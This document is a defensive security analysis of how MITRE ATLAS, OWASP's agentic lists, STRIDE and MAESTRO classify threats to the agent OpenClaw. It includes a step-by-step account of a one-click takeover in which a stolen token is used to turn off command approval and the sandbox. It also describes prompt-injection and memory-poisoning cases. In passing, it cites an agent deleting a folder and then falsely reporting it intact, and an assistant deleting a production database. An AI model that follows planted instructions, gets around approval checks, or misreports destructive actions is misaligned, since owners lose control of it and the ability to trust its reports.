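For most techniques in the report, MITRE also lists mitigations, such as asking a person to approve an action or restricting tools when the agent has read untrusted data. For Malicious Link, Escape to Host and Modify AI Agent Configuration, it lists only "Still Under Investigation". The gap matters most for Modify AI Agent Configuration because it is one of the recurring techniques. An attacker who can change the configuration may be able to turn off the approval prompts that other defenses depend on.

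### Checking OpenClaw's mapping

OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), an earlier version of the registry dated 4 February, describes each threat and assigns it an ATLAS technique. The registry uses nine technique IDs in total, which were the same in late November, so readers can compare each threat's description with the techniques in MITRE's July data.

Four of the IDs fit their threats well. Active Scanning (T0006) suits the two reconnaissance threats, and its description includes emailing an organization to see whether an agent answers. The two prompt injection IDs are also appropriate. The ID for compromised AI software (T0010.001) was a fair choice for malicious skills in February, but MITRE added a closer match in March, the sub-technique for agent tools (T0010.005).

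The other five IDs cover 15 of the registry's 22 threats, and all 15 have a better match.

| OpenClaw threat | Technique in the registry | Better technique | In ATLAS since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized command execution | T0031 Erode AI Model Integrity | T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | Oct 2023 |
| Resource exhaustion | T0031 | T0029 Denial of AI Service, for floods of messages; T0034.002 Agentic Resource Consumption, for costly tool calls | May 2021; Mar 2026 |
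| Reputation damage | T0031 | T0048.001 Reputational Harm | Oct 2023 |
| Token theft | T0040 AI Model Inference API Access | T0083 Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Sept 2025 |
| Interception of a pairing code | T0040 | T0012 Valid Accounts (a loose fit) | Jan 2022 |
| Spoofing of a permitted sender | T0040 | T0073 Impersonation | Apr 2025 |
| Listing the agent's tools | T0040 | T0084.001 Tool Definitions | Sept 2025 |
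| Extracting data from a session | T0040 | T0057 LLM Data Leakage | Oct 2023 |
| Bypass of command approval | T0043 Craft Adversarial Data | T0107 Exploitation for Defense Evasion | Jan 2026 |
| Evasion of skill moderation | T0043 | T0074 Masquerading | Apr 2025 |
| Escape from the content wrapper | T0043 | T0065 LLM Prompt Crafting | Mar 2025 |
| Configuration tampering | T0010.002 Supply Chain: Data | T0081 Modify AI Agent Configuration | Sept 2025 |
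| Data theft through web requests | T0009 Collection | T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Sept 2025 |
| Sending messages that contain private data | T0009 | T0086 | Sept 2025 |
| Credential harvesting by a skill | T0009 | T0083, for configuration files; T0055 Unsecured Credentials, for other places | Sept 2025; Oct 2023 |

The most obvious mistake in the table is T0009, which doesn't exist. It probably comes from mistaking the number of the Collection tactic, TA0009, for a technique number.

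Erode AI Model Integrity means feeding a model bad inputs until it performs worse and people lose confidence in it. None of OpenClaw's three impact threats depends on this, because an attacker can run commands through a model or use up the owner's credit with the model provider while the model works normally.

The case against T0040 is less clear-cut. T0040 refers to legitimate access to a model through its inference API, the interface that programs use to send it prompts, and someone who gets past OpenClaw's gateway can send prompts to the model behind it. But OpenClaw describes token theft as taking authentication tokens from configuration files, which is almost exactly what T0083 covers. Tool listing has an equally close match in ATLAS. OpenClaw's example of an attack is the question "What tools do you have?", and ATLAS gives nearly the same question as an example of discovering an agent's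 configuration.

Craft Adversarial Data mostly concerns inputs altered to fool a classifier, and MITRE labels it for predictive AI only. Using it is somewhat justified for skill moderation, because ClawHub now has a model review each skill, but hardly justified for the command approval threat, where the attacker fools ordinary code.

Other analysts might choose different techniques in several rows, particularly for the pairing code. Still, each row has at least one better technique that was in the catalog before 4 February, although T0107 was added only five days earlier. Most of these errors therefore existed from the start.

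The maintainers have since had time to correct them. In February, ClawHub's scanner checked a skill's name and description but not its code, and the registry recorded this limitation. By November, OpenClaw had updated that description to cover code scanning, review by a model and checks with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. So someone updates the registry when the project's defenses change, but apparently nobody is responsible for rechecking the ATLAS mapping, which refers to MITRE's catalog.

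### What the February investigation should have added

MITRE's report came out five days after the February version of the registry. The report's table lists 17 techniques and sub-techniques relevant to OpenClaw, but only three of them appear in OpenClaw's November mapping: direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and compromised AI software. The mapping omits all six entries from 30 January and the three techniques whose mitigations MITRE was still investigating.

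The gap is smaller than it looks because the registry lists configuration tampering, credential theft and sending data out through tools under other IDs. Correcting the labels would close much of the gap without identifying any new threats.

None of the registry's 22 threats describes memory poisoning. This is a real omission, because an attacker who gets a false instruction into an agent's memory can influence the agent long after the original web page or email has gone. MITRE lists the technique for OpenClaw and notes that the software stores web pages, the user's commands and output from skills in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each one. The project's list of data flows, which leaves out data stores, has the same gap.

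The registry also has no section for seven of ATLAS's 16 tactics. Some, such as AI Attack Staging, have little to do with OpenClaw, but Privilege Escalation and Command and Control are relevant to it, and both appear in MITRE's investigation.

### The cost of a wrong ID

A wrong ATLAS ID doesn't make OpenClaw easier to attack. The maintainers describe each threat in ordinary words, so a programmer who wants to fix token theft can read that the tokens are in plain text without looking up T0040.

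Wrong IDs mislead people who use them to look up other information. A volunteer who looks up Craft Adversarial Data for help with the command approval threat will find advice about adversarial examples, such as training a predictive model to resist them. That advice won't help with a checker that misreads a command split across two lines. For data theft, the correct ID would lead the volunteer to a technique for which MITRE's February report recommends human approval and limits on tool use. The volunteer would also see that MITRE rates the technique Realized, which is a reason to take the threat more seriously.

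Comparisons between projects also become unreliable. A company that searches several registries for T0086 would conclude that OpenClaw had overlooked data theft through tools, although its registry lists two such threats. The same company might see Erode AI Model Integrity and credit OpenClaw with an analysis of degraded models that nobody has done. The second error is more dangerous because an ATLAS number looks like evidence that someone has checked the threat against an outside standard.

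A short script could catch some of these errors by comparing a registry's IDs with MITRE's data file at each release. It would flag six of the 15 threats, because T0009 is missing from the file and T0043 is meant for predictive AI. The other nine have IDs that exist and apply to agents, so a person has to read the descriptions to check them. The script would also raise some false alarms, because MITRE's file contains errors. Its entry on using stolen session cookies has only the Predictive AI label, although the text is about chat histories and agent control panels. The entry's link to the technique for stealing cookies also goes to Deploy AI Agent instead.

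## Finding threats with the OWASP agentic lists

ATLAS has 178 techniques and sub-techniques, more than most volunteers will review in an evening. OWASP's main list of agent risks has ten entries, so a maintainer can read it in a few minutes and check whether the project's registry has a threat for each one. This check would have exposed at least one gap in OpenClaw's registry, since memory poisoning is sixth on OWASP's list but is not among the registry's 22 threats.

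The entries in OWASP's short agentic list don't always reflect real attacks, and people don't always copy them correctly, so the list is not a good check on its own.

### The taxonomy and the Top 10

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative has published two lists of agent threats. The longer one is the taxonomy in *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the February 2025 version had 15 threats, numbered T1 to T15. OWASP has since added T16 and T17. The document, which OWASP calls a "threat-model-based reference", also contains a reference architecture for agents, mitigation strategies and example threat models. It suits an analyst who has just diagrammed a system and wants to know what could go wrong with it.

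The shorter list is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published on 9 December 2025 and numbered ASI01 to ASI10. It covers the risks OWASP considers most serious. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* explains that each entry refers to the taxonomy and to OWASP's older Top 10 for LLM Applications.

The Top 10 leaves out some of what the taxonomy covers. For example, it has no separate entry for T8, Repudiation and Untraceability, which *Agent Security*, a newsletter review of the taxonomy, describes as "Accountability evasion". OpenClaw's registry has no separate entry for it either. A volunteer who checked the registry against only the Top 10 would probably miss this gap, so the taxonomy is better for finding threats and the Top 10 is better as a quick check afterwards.

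### The ten entries in open frameworks

The table below gives an example of each entry, mostly from OpenClaw. The tool misuse example adapts a scenario in Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports the backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that CrewAI and dozens of other agent frameworks use to call language models. *ASI Tracker*, by the GitHub user ppcvote (2026), describes the attack on ElizaOS, an open framework popular for agents that trade cryptocurrency.

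| Entry | Meaning | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. | Hidden text on a web page makes OpenClaw run an attacker's script. | Research demonstration |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way. | While researching a social media post, OpenClaw obeys a hidden instruction and puts a password in the post. | Hypothetical |
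| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone uses the agent's credentials or permissions beyond their intended scope. | An outsider takes the owner's credentials from an OpenClaw control panel left open to the internet. | Exposed panels found by a researcher |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A component that the agent relies on is malicious or has a flaw. | Nearly 47,000 downloads of LiteLLM take place in the three hours when a backdoored release is available. | Incident, March 2026 |
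| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that its owner did not intend it to run. | A command split across two lines gets past OpenClaw's check for approved commands. | Published vulnerability |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory affects what it does later. | An attacker plants text in ElizaOS's memory through Discord, and a user's later request on X triggers a transfer of cryptocurrency. | Research demonstration |
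| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept false or altered messages from one another. | In a group chat, a stranger's bot copies the name of one OpenClaw agent and gives orders to another. | Hypothetical |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and grows. | One OpenClaw agent misreads the date of a school trip, a second books trains for the wrong day and a third pays for them. | Hypothetical |
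| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person does something unsafe because the agent is persuasive. | A poisoned page leads OpenClaw to tell the parent that the permission form needs a special viewer, and the parent approves the malicious download. | Hypothetical |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent acts outside its intended scope, with or without an attacker. | OpenClaw deletes a folder after the owner told it to change nothing, then reports that the folder is intact. | Hypothetical |

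The entries overlap a good deal. Prompt injection has no entry of its own, but OWASP connects it with six of the ten, according to Help Net Security. ElizaOS's poisoned memory also hijacks the agent's goal, and ppcvote lists it under both headings. A maintainer who wrote a separate threat for every heading would describe the same attack several times. It makes more sense to split a threat only where its parts need different defenses.

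### Least agency

The Top 10 also introduces a design principle called least agency. Security engineers have long followed least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. According to Auth0, a company that sells login software, least agency also limits how much an agent may do with that access before it has to check with a person.

For the school email job, least privilege might mean letting the agent read only messages from the school's address. Under least agency, the agent could notify the parent on its own but would have to ask before downloading a file or running a command. Least agency could also mean using no agent, since an ordinary mail filter can forward every email from the school.

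The principle doesn't specify how much autonomy is too much. Help Net Security describes a more specific test from Meta, the "Agents Rule of Two". It builds on three properties that the programmer Simon Willison identified as a dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Under Meta's rule, an agent that works without human approval may have at most two of them.

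The school job has all three properties if the agent can read the inbox, open emails from strangers, and freely send messages or fetch web pages. If the software lets it message only the parent and blocks its web requests, the agent largely loses the third property and could reasonably run unattended, though the parent would have to download the permission form by hand. OpenClaw's usual single-user setup, which has no approval prompts, gives the agent far more autonomy than the principle of least agency allows.

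### Who writes and ranks the lists

In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) credit "hundreds" of contributors. In its press release, OWASP (2025) puts the number at over 100. Neither figure shows how many people wrote substantial parts of the list.

At least some of the drafting happened in public on GitHub. In *Update ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication*, a contributor proposed text for that entry with six example vulnerabilities and six attack scenarios. A reviewer praised the draft and made a few minor comments, the most important being that it lacked a mapping to OWASP's earlier frameworks.

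An expert board then evaluated the list, with members from organizations including the American standards agency NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco and Oracle. Most open-source projects could not arrange as strong a review for their own registries.

Security companies take part at every stage. Katz, one of the leads, works for the security company Tenable, and industry sponsors help fund the wider project. OWASP's press release ends with 19 endorsements, mostly from companies and none from a maintainer speaking for an open-source agent framework. The company HUMAN used its endorsement to promote its product for governing agents. In OODA Loop's *The Real-World Attacks Behind OWASP Agentic AI Top 10*, a vendor says the list cites two of its discoveries.

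These companies find many of the attacks, so a list without them would be worse, but they also benefit when a list gives prominence to a risk that their products address. A few people also work on several lists. Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of Zenity, sat on the agentic list's review board, and Zenity helped MITRE write the agent entries in ATLAS. So when ATLAS and OWASP both include a threat, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent groups would be.

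OWASP most likely used expert judgment to rank the entries in the agentic list. It calls the guidance "data-driven" in its press release, but neither the release nor the launch post gives incident counts, vote totals or a formula.

OWASP did use incident data for the next edition of its LLM list, released on 3 August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the project analyzed 7,714 incidents and compared them with a community vote, which remained the main basis for the ranking. In the press release (OWASP, 2026), Bargury calls this edition the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. Bargury adds that the two agree most clearly on Excessive Agency (giving a system more abilities or freedom than its task requires), which is now third on the list.

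Prompt injection, the top entry, ranked higher in the vote than in the data, and would not have made the top ten on raw incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so few clean exploits reach public databases. The security engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that practitioners ranked misinformation low although it appears often in the data.

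OWASP's explanation is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it. They would look the same if attackers rarely used prompt injection, or if databases recorded successful injections as data leaks. The reasoning could also become circular, with many incidents taken as evidence that a risk is serious and few taken as evidence that defenders take it seriously. A project should therefore not copy OWASP's order into its own ratings, because a small framework's most urgent problem may be one that OWASP ranks ninth.

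### Does every entry rest on an incident?

Many descriptions of the agentic list present it as a record of past incidents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* calls it "built from real incidents, not theory". Polygraf AI, a vendor, claims that every entry is "mapped to a confirmed production incident". OWASP encouraged this view, since Sotiropoulos and colleagues write of all ten entries, "These are not theoretical risks."

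But Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an example for only six of the risks. They describe identity abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and exploitation of human trust in general terms.

Of the six named cases, only two were incidents. In one, Amazon released its coding assistant, Amazon Q, with an attacker's destructive prompt inside it. In the other, Replit's assistant deleted a production database, although nobody had attacked it. The other four were findings by security researchers: EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot, an exploit involving GitHub's tool server, a code-execution flaw in AutoGPT, and an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini. These findings are good evidence that such attacks work, but they don't show that criminals had used them.

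OWASP also keeps an incident tracker on GitHub, a table that lists exploits and incidents together and links each to entries in OWASP's lists. In autumn 2025 it had 17 rows. Most described researchers' findings, but at least four described real attacks or failures: the Amazon Q and Replit cases, a Google coding agent that wiped a user's directory, and a malicious package that posed as a tool from the email company Postmark and secretly copied users' emails to an attacker.

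None of the 17 rows cited ASI08 or ASI09. The Postmark row cited ASI07, but it is weak evidence for that entry because the package was a tool, not another agent. ppcvote's proposal includes a better case for identity abuse. In March 2025, an attacker broke into the dashboard of AIXBT, a cryptocurrency agent, and queued instructions that made the agent send away about $106,000.

The claim that every entry rests on a confirmed incident is therefore too strong. Help Net Security more accurately reports that OWASP's 2026 review of agent security links documented flaws and breaches to "nearly every category of agentic risk", whereas the previous year's edition cataloged "plausible threats".

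A lack of incidents is weak evidence against some entries. If an agent persuades its owner to approve a harmful action, the log shows an approved action, and the owner may never realize anything went wrong. A cascade requires several connected agents, which an ordinary home installation may not have. Both threats belong in a registry, but readers should be able to see that there is less evidence for them. ATLAS shows this with maturity labels, and the Top 10 would be more useful with something similar.

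### What the incident data leave out

The tracker has three rules for new entries. Contributors must reference other vendors' work without repeating it, analyze incidents as threats to agents, and exclude simple chatbots. The first rule seems to assume that the contributor is a vendor, but outsiders can propose entries. On 11 May 2026, ppcvote proposed three cases involving cryptocurrency agents, which the tracker had not covered. The oldest case was from November 2024. The proposal was still open on 1 June.

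OWASP's other figures are also incomplete. Its 2026 review follows 53 agent projects, and Help Net Security lists the five with the most advisories. The workflow platform n8n is first with 57, and AutoGPT is third with 15. OpenClaw had 535 advisories by the end of April, so the review must have left it out, used older data or counted differently. Anyone who relied on that list would miss the open agent project with by far the most advisories.

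The project also publishes a quarterly round-up of incidents, which OWASP (2026) describes as "not designed to be an exhaustive report". One of the main cases in the early 2026 round-up was a breach of Mexican government agencies. According to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate parts of their work. They did not target the victims' own agents, so the case is little help in identifying the threats an agent framework faces.

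### Other additions in 2026

OWASP's September announcement included the Agent Control Standard, which its developers had launched in May and then donated to the project. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines hooks, points in an agent's operation where other software can apply a safety policy. An owner could in principle write one policy and use it with several frameworks, but only if the maintainers of each framework add the hooks. The standard describes a way to control agents, so it belongs among a registry's mitigations and does not help find threats.

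Zenity was involved here too. BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* names Bargury and Rock Lambros, both of Zenity, among the coordinators. Lambros also co-leads the project behind the 2026 LLM list, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*.

A separate OWASP Top 10 covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* recommends reading it with the agentic list if an agent uses MCP. OWASP also published a guide to building secure MCP servers in February 2026, according to AI Era's *OWASP*. With separate lists for models, agents and tool connections, a volunteer may now have to keep track of three numbering schemes. In September OWASP released a "crosswalk" that connects its guidance with other security frameworks, which should help.

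### Errors in copying the lists

Some of the confusion began at OWASP. Its press release for the agentic list uses a pre-publication name, "Agent Behavior Hijacking", for the entry published as Agent Goal Hijack. In autumn 2025, one case in the tracker was labeled "ASI17", which doesn't exist. This was evidently a mistake for T17, the supply chain threat in the taxonomy, and OWASP later changed the label to ASI04.

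Other people introduced further errors:

- Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025) calls the first entry "Agent Goal Hike" and puts identity abuse second, where the published list has tool misuse.
- FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a reference page from a foundation for open-source finance software, shows only six of the ten entries. Tool misuse is one of those missing.
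- MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, part of another threat modeling method for agents, takes over T1 to T15 from OWASP and then numbers its own threats T16 to T47. "T17" can therefore mean two different things.
- In the tracker proposal, ppcvote assigns ASI09 to a case in which a person talked an agent called Freysa into giving away money. ASI09 concerns agents that mislead people, so the label is the wrong way round.

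The most confusing example is the Palo Alto Networks post about OpenClaw, published on 29 January 2026, seven weeks after OWASP published the Top 10. The post presents a table as an assessment of OpenClaw against OWASP's list, but the table's labels (A01 to A10) and most of its entry names differ from OWASP's.

| Palo Alto Networks' entry | Closest published entry |
|---|---|
| A01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack |
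| A02 Insecure Agent Tool Invocation | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| A03 Excessive Agent Autonomy | None (closest to the principle of least agency) |
| A04 Missing Human-in-the-Loop Controls | None |
| A05 Agent Memory Poisoning | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning |
| A06 Insecure Third-Party Integrations | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| A07 Insufficient Privilege Separation | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse |
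| A08 Supply Chain Model Risk | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| A09 Unbounded Agent-to-Agent Actions | ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
| A10 Lack of Runtime Monitoring & Guardrails | None |

Only the first two entries have the same position in both lists. Someone who assumed that A05 and ASI05 were the same would file memory poisoning under code execution. The table has no row for unexpected code execution, even though running commands is one of the main things OpenClaw does. It also has no rows for cascading failures, exploitation of human trust or rogue agents.

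OWASP does not seem to have published any list with these names. The "A01" format resembles OWASP's Top 10 for web applications, so the numbering may come from there. An unofficial draft of an agentic Top 10 existed in December 2024, in a GitHub repository listed by Ecosyste.ms, but nothing connects it to the post. Palo Alto Networks certainly knew the real list, since one of its vice presidents endorsed it in OWASP's press release and the company's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025) uses the correct numbers. The post's list is more likely a mistake than a deliberate revision.

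Some of the table is still useful. For example, the memory row matches MITRE's February finding that OpenClaw doesn't record how far to trust what it stores. But the table doesn't support the post's conclusion that OpenClaw is open to "a full spectrum failure" on the OWASP list, because the A09 row describes OpenClaw as a single agent and identifies a risk only in possible future versions.

*From Clawdbot to OpenClaw*, Ganor's post for the internet company Akamai, also finds that OpenClaw's weaknesses align with the agentic Top 10. The list's categories are so broad that almost any agent with tools, memory and downloadable extensions would match several of them. A match therefore shows that a threat is worth investigating but gives little indication of how well the software resists it.

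Maintainers can prevent most numbering errors by giving the list's name, its edition and the entry's full name, as in "OWASP Agentic Top 10 (2026), ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning". Readers who see only "A06" or "T17" have to guess which list it comes from.

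## Running one attack through all three frameworks

At the end of January 2026, OpenClaw fixed a flaw that let a malicious web page take over the computer of a user who opened it. The flaw, CVE-2026-25253, is a good test of STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP agentic Top 10 because the attack has several distinct steps. The attack also doesn't fit easily into lists of AI attacks, because the attacker never has to manipulate a language model.

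### The one-click takeover

OpenClaw users can manage the gateway through a control page in their browser. After the parent logs in, the page stores a token, a secret string that the gateway accepts as proof of identity. The attack works on anyone who has logged in this way:

1. The parent clicks a link, perhaps in an email that looks like the school's, and the attacker's web page runs a script in the browser.
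2. The script opens the control page and points it to the attacker's server instead of the parent's gateway. The control page connects without checking the address and sends the token.
3. The script connects to the real gateway on the parent's computer. The gateway accepts because it doesn't check which website a connection comes from.
4. The script logs in with the stolen token.
5. It changes the agent's configuration so that commands no longer need approval.
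6. It changes another setting so that commands run directly on the computer and not in a sandbox.
7. It runs commands on the computer.

OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, rates the severity 8.8 out of 10. Limiting the gateway to connections from its own computer doesn't prevent the attack, because the parent's browser runs on that computer and relays the attack. The fixed version, 2026.1.29, makes users confirm a new gateway address before the control page connects to it.

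Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst, who found the flaw, told The Hacker News (2026) that the attack takes milliseconds. Levin added that OpenClaw's sandbox and other guardrails were meant to contain a model that had turned harmful, for example after a prompt injection. They don't limit this attack, because the stolen token carries administrator rights that let the attacker turn them off.

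### Classifying the steps

PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution*, a copy of MITRE's case study, gives an ATLAS tactic for each step. The table adds the closest technique, STRIDE category and OWASP category.

| Step | STRIDE | ATLAS tactic and technique | OWASP agentic Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent clicks a link and a script runs | Spoofing, if the email poses as the school's | Execution: Malicious Link (T0011.003) | None |
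| The control page sends the token to the attacker | Spoofing of the gateway; information disclosure | Credential Access: Exploitation for Credential Access | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| The website connects to the local gateway | Spoofing of the control page | Defense Evasion: Exploitation for Defense Evasion (T0107) | None |
| The script logs in with the token | Spoofing of the parent; elevation of privilege | Privilege Escalation: Valid Accounts (T0012) | ASI03 |
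| The script turns off command approval | Tampering | Defense Evasion: Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) | None |
| The script moves commands out of the sandbox | Tampering; elevation of privilege | Privilege Escalation: Escape to Host (T0105) | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution, loosely |
| The script runs commands on the computer | Elevation of privilege | Execution: AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053) | ASI05 |

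Other analysts would fill in some cells differently. Even the official records classify the flaw differently. The advisory classifies it as CWE-668 in the standard list of software weaknesses, while NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), the US government's vulnerability database entry, lists CWE-669.

ATLAS looks best in the table, with a fairly specific technique for nearly every step, partly because MITRE wrote some of these entries with the attack in mind. According to PromptRiskDB, the Malicious Link entry gives the example of an agent that accepts connections from any website, and the Escape to Host entry describes an attacker who turns off user confirmations to run commands outside the sandbox.

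### What a volunteer would have asked beforehand

A fairer test is to imagine a volunteer reviewing OpenClaw in early January 2026, before anyone had published the flaw.

With STRIDE, the volunteer would check the connection between the control page and the gateway against each of the six categories. Under spoofing, they would ask whether another website could pose as the control page, or another server as the gateway. Those two questions would reveal the flaw. Under elevation of privilege, they might also ask why the token for everyday use can turn off the approval prompts.

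But the volunteer would ask these questions only if the connection was on the diagram. None of the six data flows in OpenClaw's threat model runs between a browser and the gateway, so someone who carefully applied STRIDE to that list could have missed the attack. STRIDE also treats each threat separately, so the volunteer might record a leaked token and a weak connection check as two moderate problems without seeing that together they let an attacker take over the computer.

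One ATLAS entry, Modify AI Agent Configuration, could have helped by prompting the volunteer to ask who could change the settings that restrain the agent. It had been in the catalog since September 2025. MITRE added the entries for malicious links, sandbox escape and the two kinds of exploitation too late to help, on 30 January, the day OpenClaw released the fix. ATT&CK already had older versions of most of these, but a volunteer looking for AI attacks might not have checked it.

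This delay is built into the catalog. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes that ATLAS relies on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios. ATLAS is therefore more useful to later projects than to the first victim. A maintainer of another framework with a local gateway can now read the Malicious Link entry and check whether any website can connect to its gateway.

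The Cisco report also faults ATLAS for prescribing no controls. The catalog does list mitigations for many techniques, but the criticism is fair for this attack. In May 2026, PromptRiskDB listed no mitigations for *Modify AI Agent Configuration* or *Exploitation for Defense Evasion*. Effective ones exist, such as checking which website each connection comes from, but they come from ordinary web security.

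The OWASP agentic Top 10 was seven weeks old when OpenClaw released the fix. Under ASI03, the volunteer would have asked which credentials the software holds and what a thief could do with them. Under ASI05, they would have asked what could cause a command to run. Both are useful questions about the damage, but nothing in the ten entries suggests looking at a browser. The first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, doesn't apply because the model does nothing in this attack.

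*MCPThreatHive* (2026), which presents a system for tracking threats to MCP, makes the opposite criticism, that STRIDE and ATLAS model concrete system actions, such as opening files and making connections, and don't naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning. This is a reasonable criticism of STRIDE, as the school email showed, but a weak one of ATLAS, which has entries for prompt injection and memory poisoning. STRIDE's questions suit the one-click takeover so well because every step in it was a concrete system action.

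### The same weak point a month later

The company Oasis Security found a second flaw that let a website take over OpenClaw, and version 2026.2.25 fixed it. grokify's *OpenClaw Case Study*, a volunteer's threat model of this flaw, describes how a malicious page again connected to the gateway on the visitor's own computer. This time the page's script guessed the gateway's password. The gateway did not limit password attempts from the same machine, and it automatically approved new devices connecting from that machine.

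Both attacks exploited the assumption that a connection from the owner's computer comes from the owner. The threat "any website may reach the gateway through the owner's browser" would have covered both attacks, while an entry about the missing address check would have covered only the first. grokify's diagram shows the gap well by drawing one boundary around the browser and another around the zone the software trusts because it is local.

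The labels in the case study are less reliable. grokify maps the flaw to STRIDE, ATT&CK, ATLAS, two OWASP lists and the list of software weaknesses. The ATLAS entry is prompt injection, which the attack doesn't need, and its number is given as T0024 instead of T0051. The STRIDE table leaves tampering blank, although grokify says the attacker gains full control. The most helpful label is probably Broken Authentication, from OWASP's list for APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). That list covers general software, but the label describes this flaw better than anything in the agentic Top 10.

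### Three analyses of the same software

Three threat models of OpenClaw appeared in February 2026, each using a different framework. One was the project's own registry, arranged by ATLAS tactic. Another was Huang's *OpenClaw Threat Model* (2026), published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The third was Project Feral's *Threat Modeling OpenClaw (Moltbot) with OWASP ASI + CSA MAESTRO* (2026), from the security firm SecuraAI.

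Huang, who heads DistributedApps.ai, used MAESTRO, a method that divides an agent system into seven layers. The analyst looks for threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross several layers. Huang found 39 threats and rated 11 critical.

| MAESTRO layer | What it contains | One of Huang's threats | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model and its input | An uploaded image contains hidden instructions. | 5 |
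| 2. Data operations | Credentials, history and memory | An attacker plants false information in the agent's memory. | 6 |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Tools, sessions and the sandbox | A message gets the agent to delete files. | 6 |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Networks, containers and the host | The gateway accepts connections from the network without a login. | 6 |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, monitoring and tests | An attacker edits the logs to hide an attack. | 5 |
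| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and identities | A setting lets anyone message the agent. | 6 |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Extensions and other agents | A plugin relies on a compromised package. | 5 |

Project Feral combined MAESTRO with the OWASP agentic Top 10 and gave its threats STRIDE labels, so it isn't a test of OWASP's list alone. It reports ten threats, but its public page shows only six, and readers have to submit an email address to get the rest.

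The table compares some of the main threats. "Not shown" means that a threat is not among Project Feral's public six.

| Threat | OpenClaw's registry | Huang | Project Feral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in a chat message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious skill or plugin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credentials stored in plain text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory poisoning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Credentials sent to the model provider | No | No | Yes |
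| Escape from the sandbox | No | Yes | Not shown |
| Misuse of one agent by another | No | Yes | Not shown |
| Tampering with logs | No | Yes | Not shown |
| Hidden instructions in a fetched web page | Yes | No | Not shown |
| Tampering with the agent's configuration | Yes | No | Not shown |
| Evasion of the marketplace's checks on skills | Yes | No | Not shown |
| A website reaches the local gateway through the browser | No | No | Not shown |

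If closely related threats count as matches, about 21 of Huang's 39 threats have no counterpart in the registry, while 4 of the registry's 22 have none in Huang's analysis. The registry also lacks two of Project Feral's six threats: memory poisoning and the danger of sending all communication through one gateway. Someone else would match a few threats differently, but Huang's list would still be much broader than the registry.

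Huang's list is the longest of the three, but the difference in length overstates how much more it covers. Malicious code in skills and plugins accounts for four of its threats, spread over two layers. Two of its monitoring entries, missing safety tests and missing detection of unusual behavior, describe absent defenses rather than ways to attack. Its most serious omission is the poisoned web page, which is the threat that the school job most obviously raises. The closest entry covers only files that someone uploads through a chat.

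Memory poisoning shows why a second threat analysis is useful. Huang found it in an extension that stores past conversations, and Project Feral found it in the agent's searchable database, where planted text can sit unused until the owner asks about something similar. Project Feral also reports that credentials can end up in the text the software sends to an outside model provider. OpenClaw's maintainers may have overlooked this threat because their list of data flows leaves out the provider.

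These results don't show that MAESTRO finds more threats than ATLAS. ATLAS already had an entry for memory poisoning when OpenClaw's maintainers wrote the registry, and an analyst using MAESTRO can still consider web pages. The three groups had different skills, purposes and amounts of time. In the student experiments with STRIDE, results varied widely even between teams using the same method on the same system, so differences between people could easily account for the gaps.

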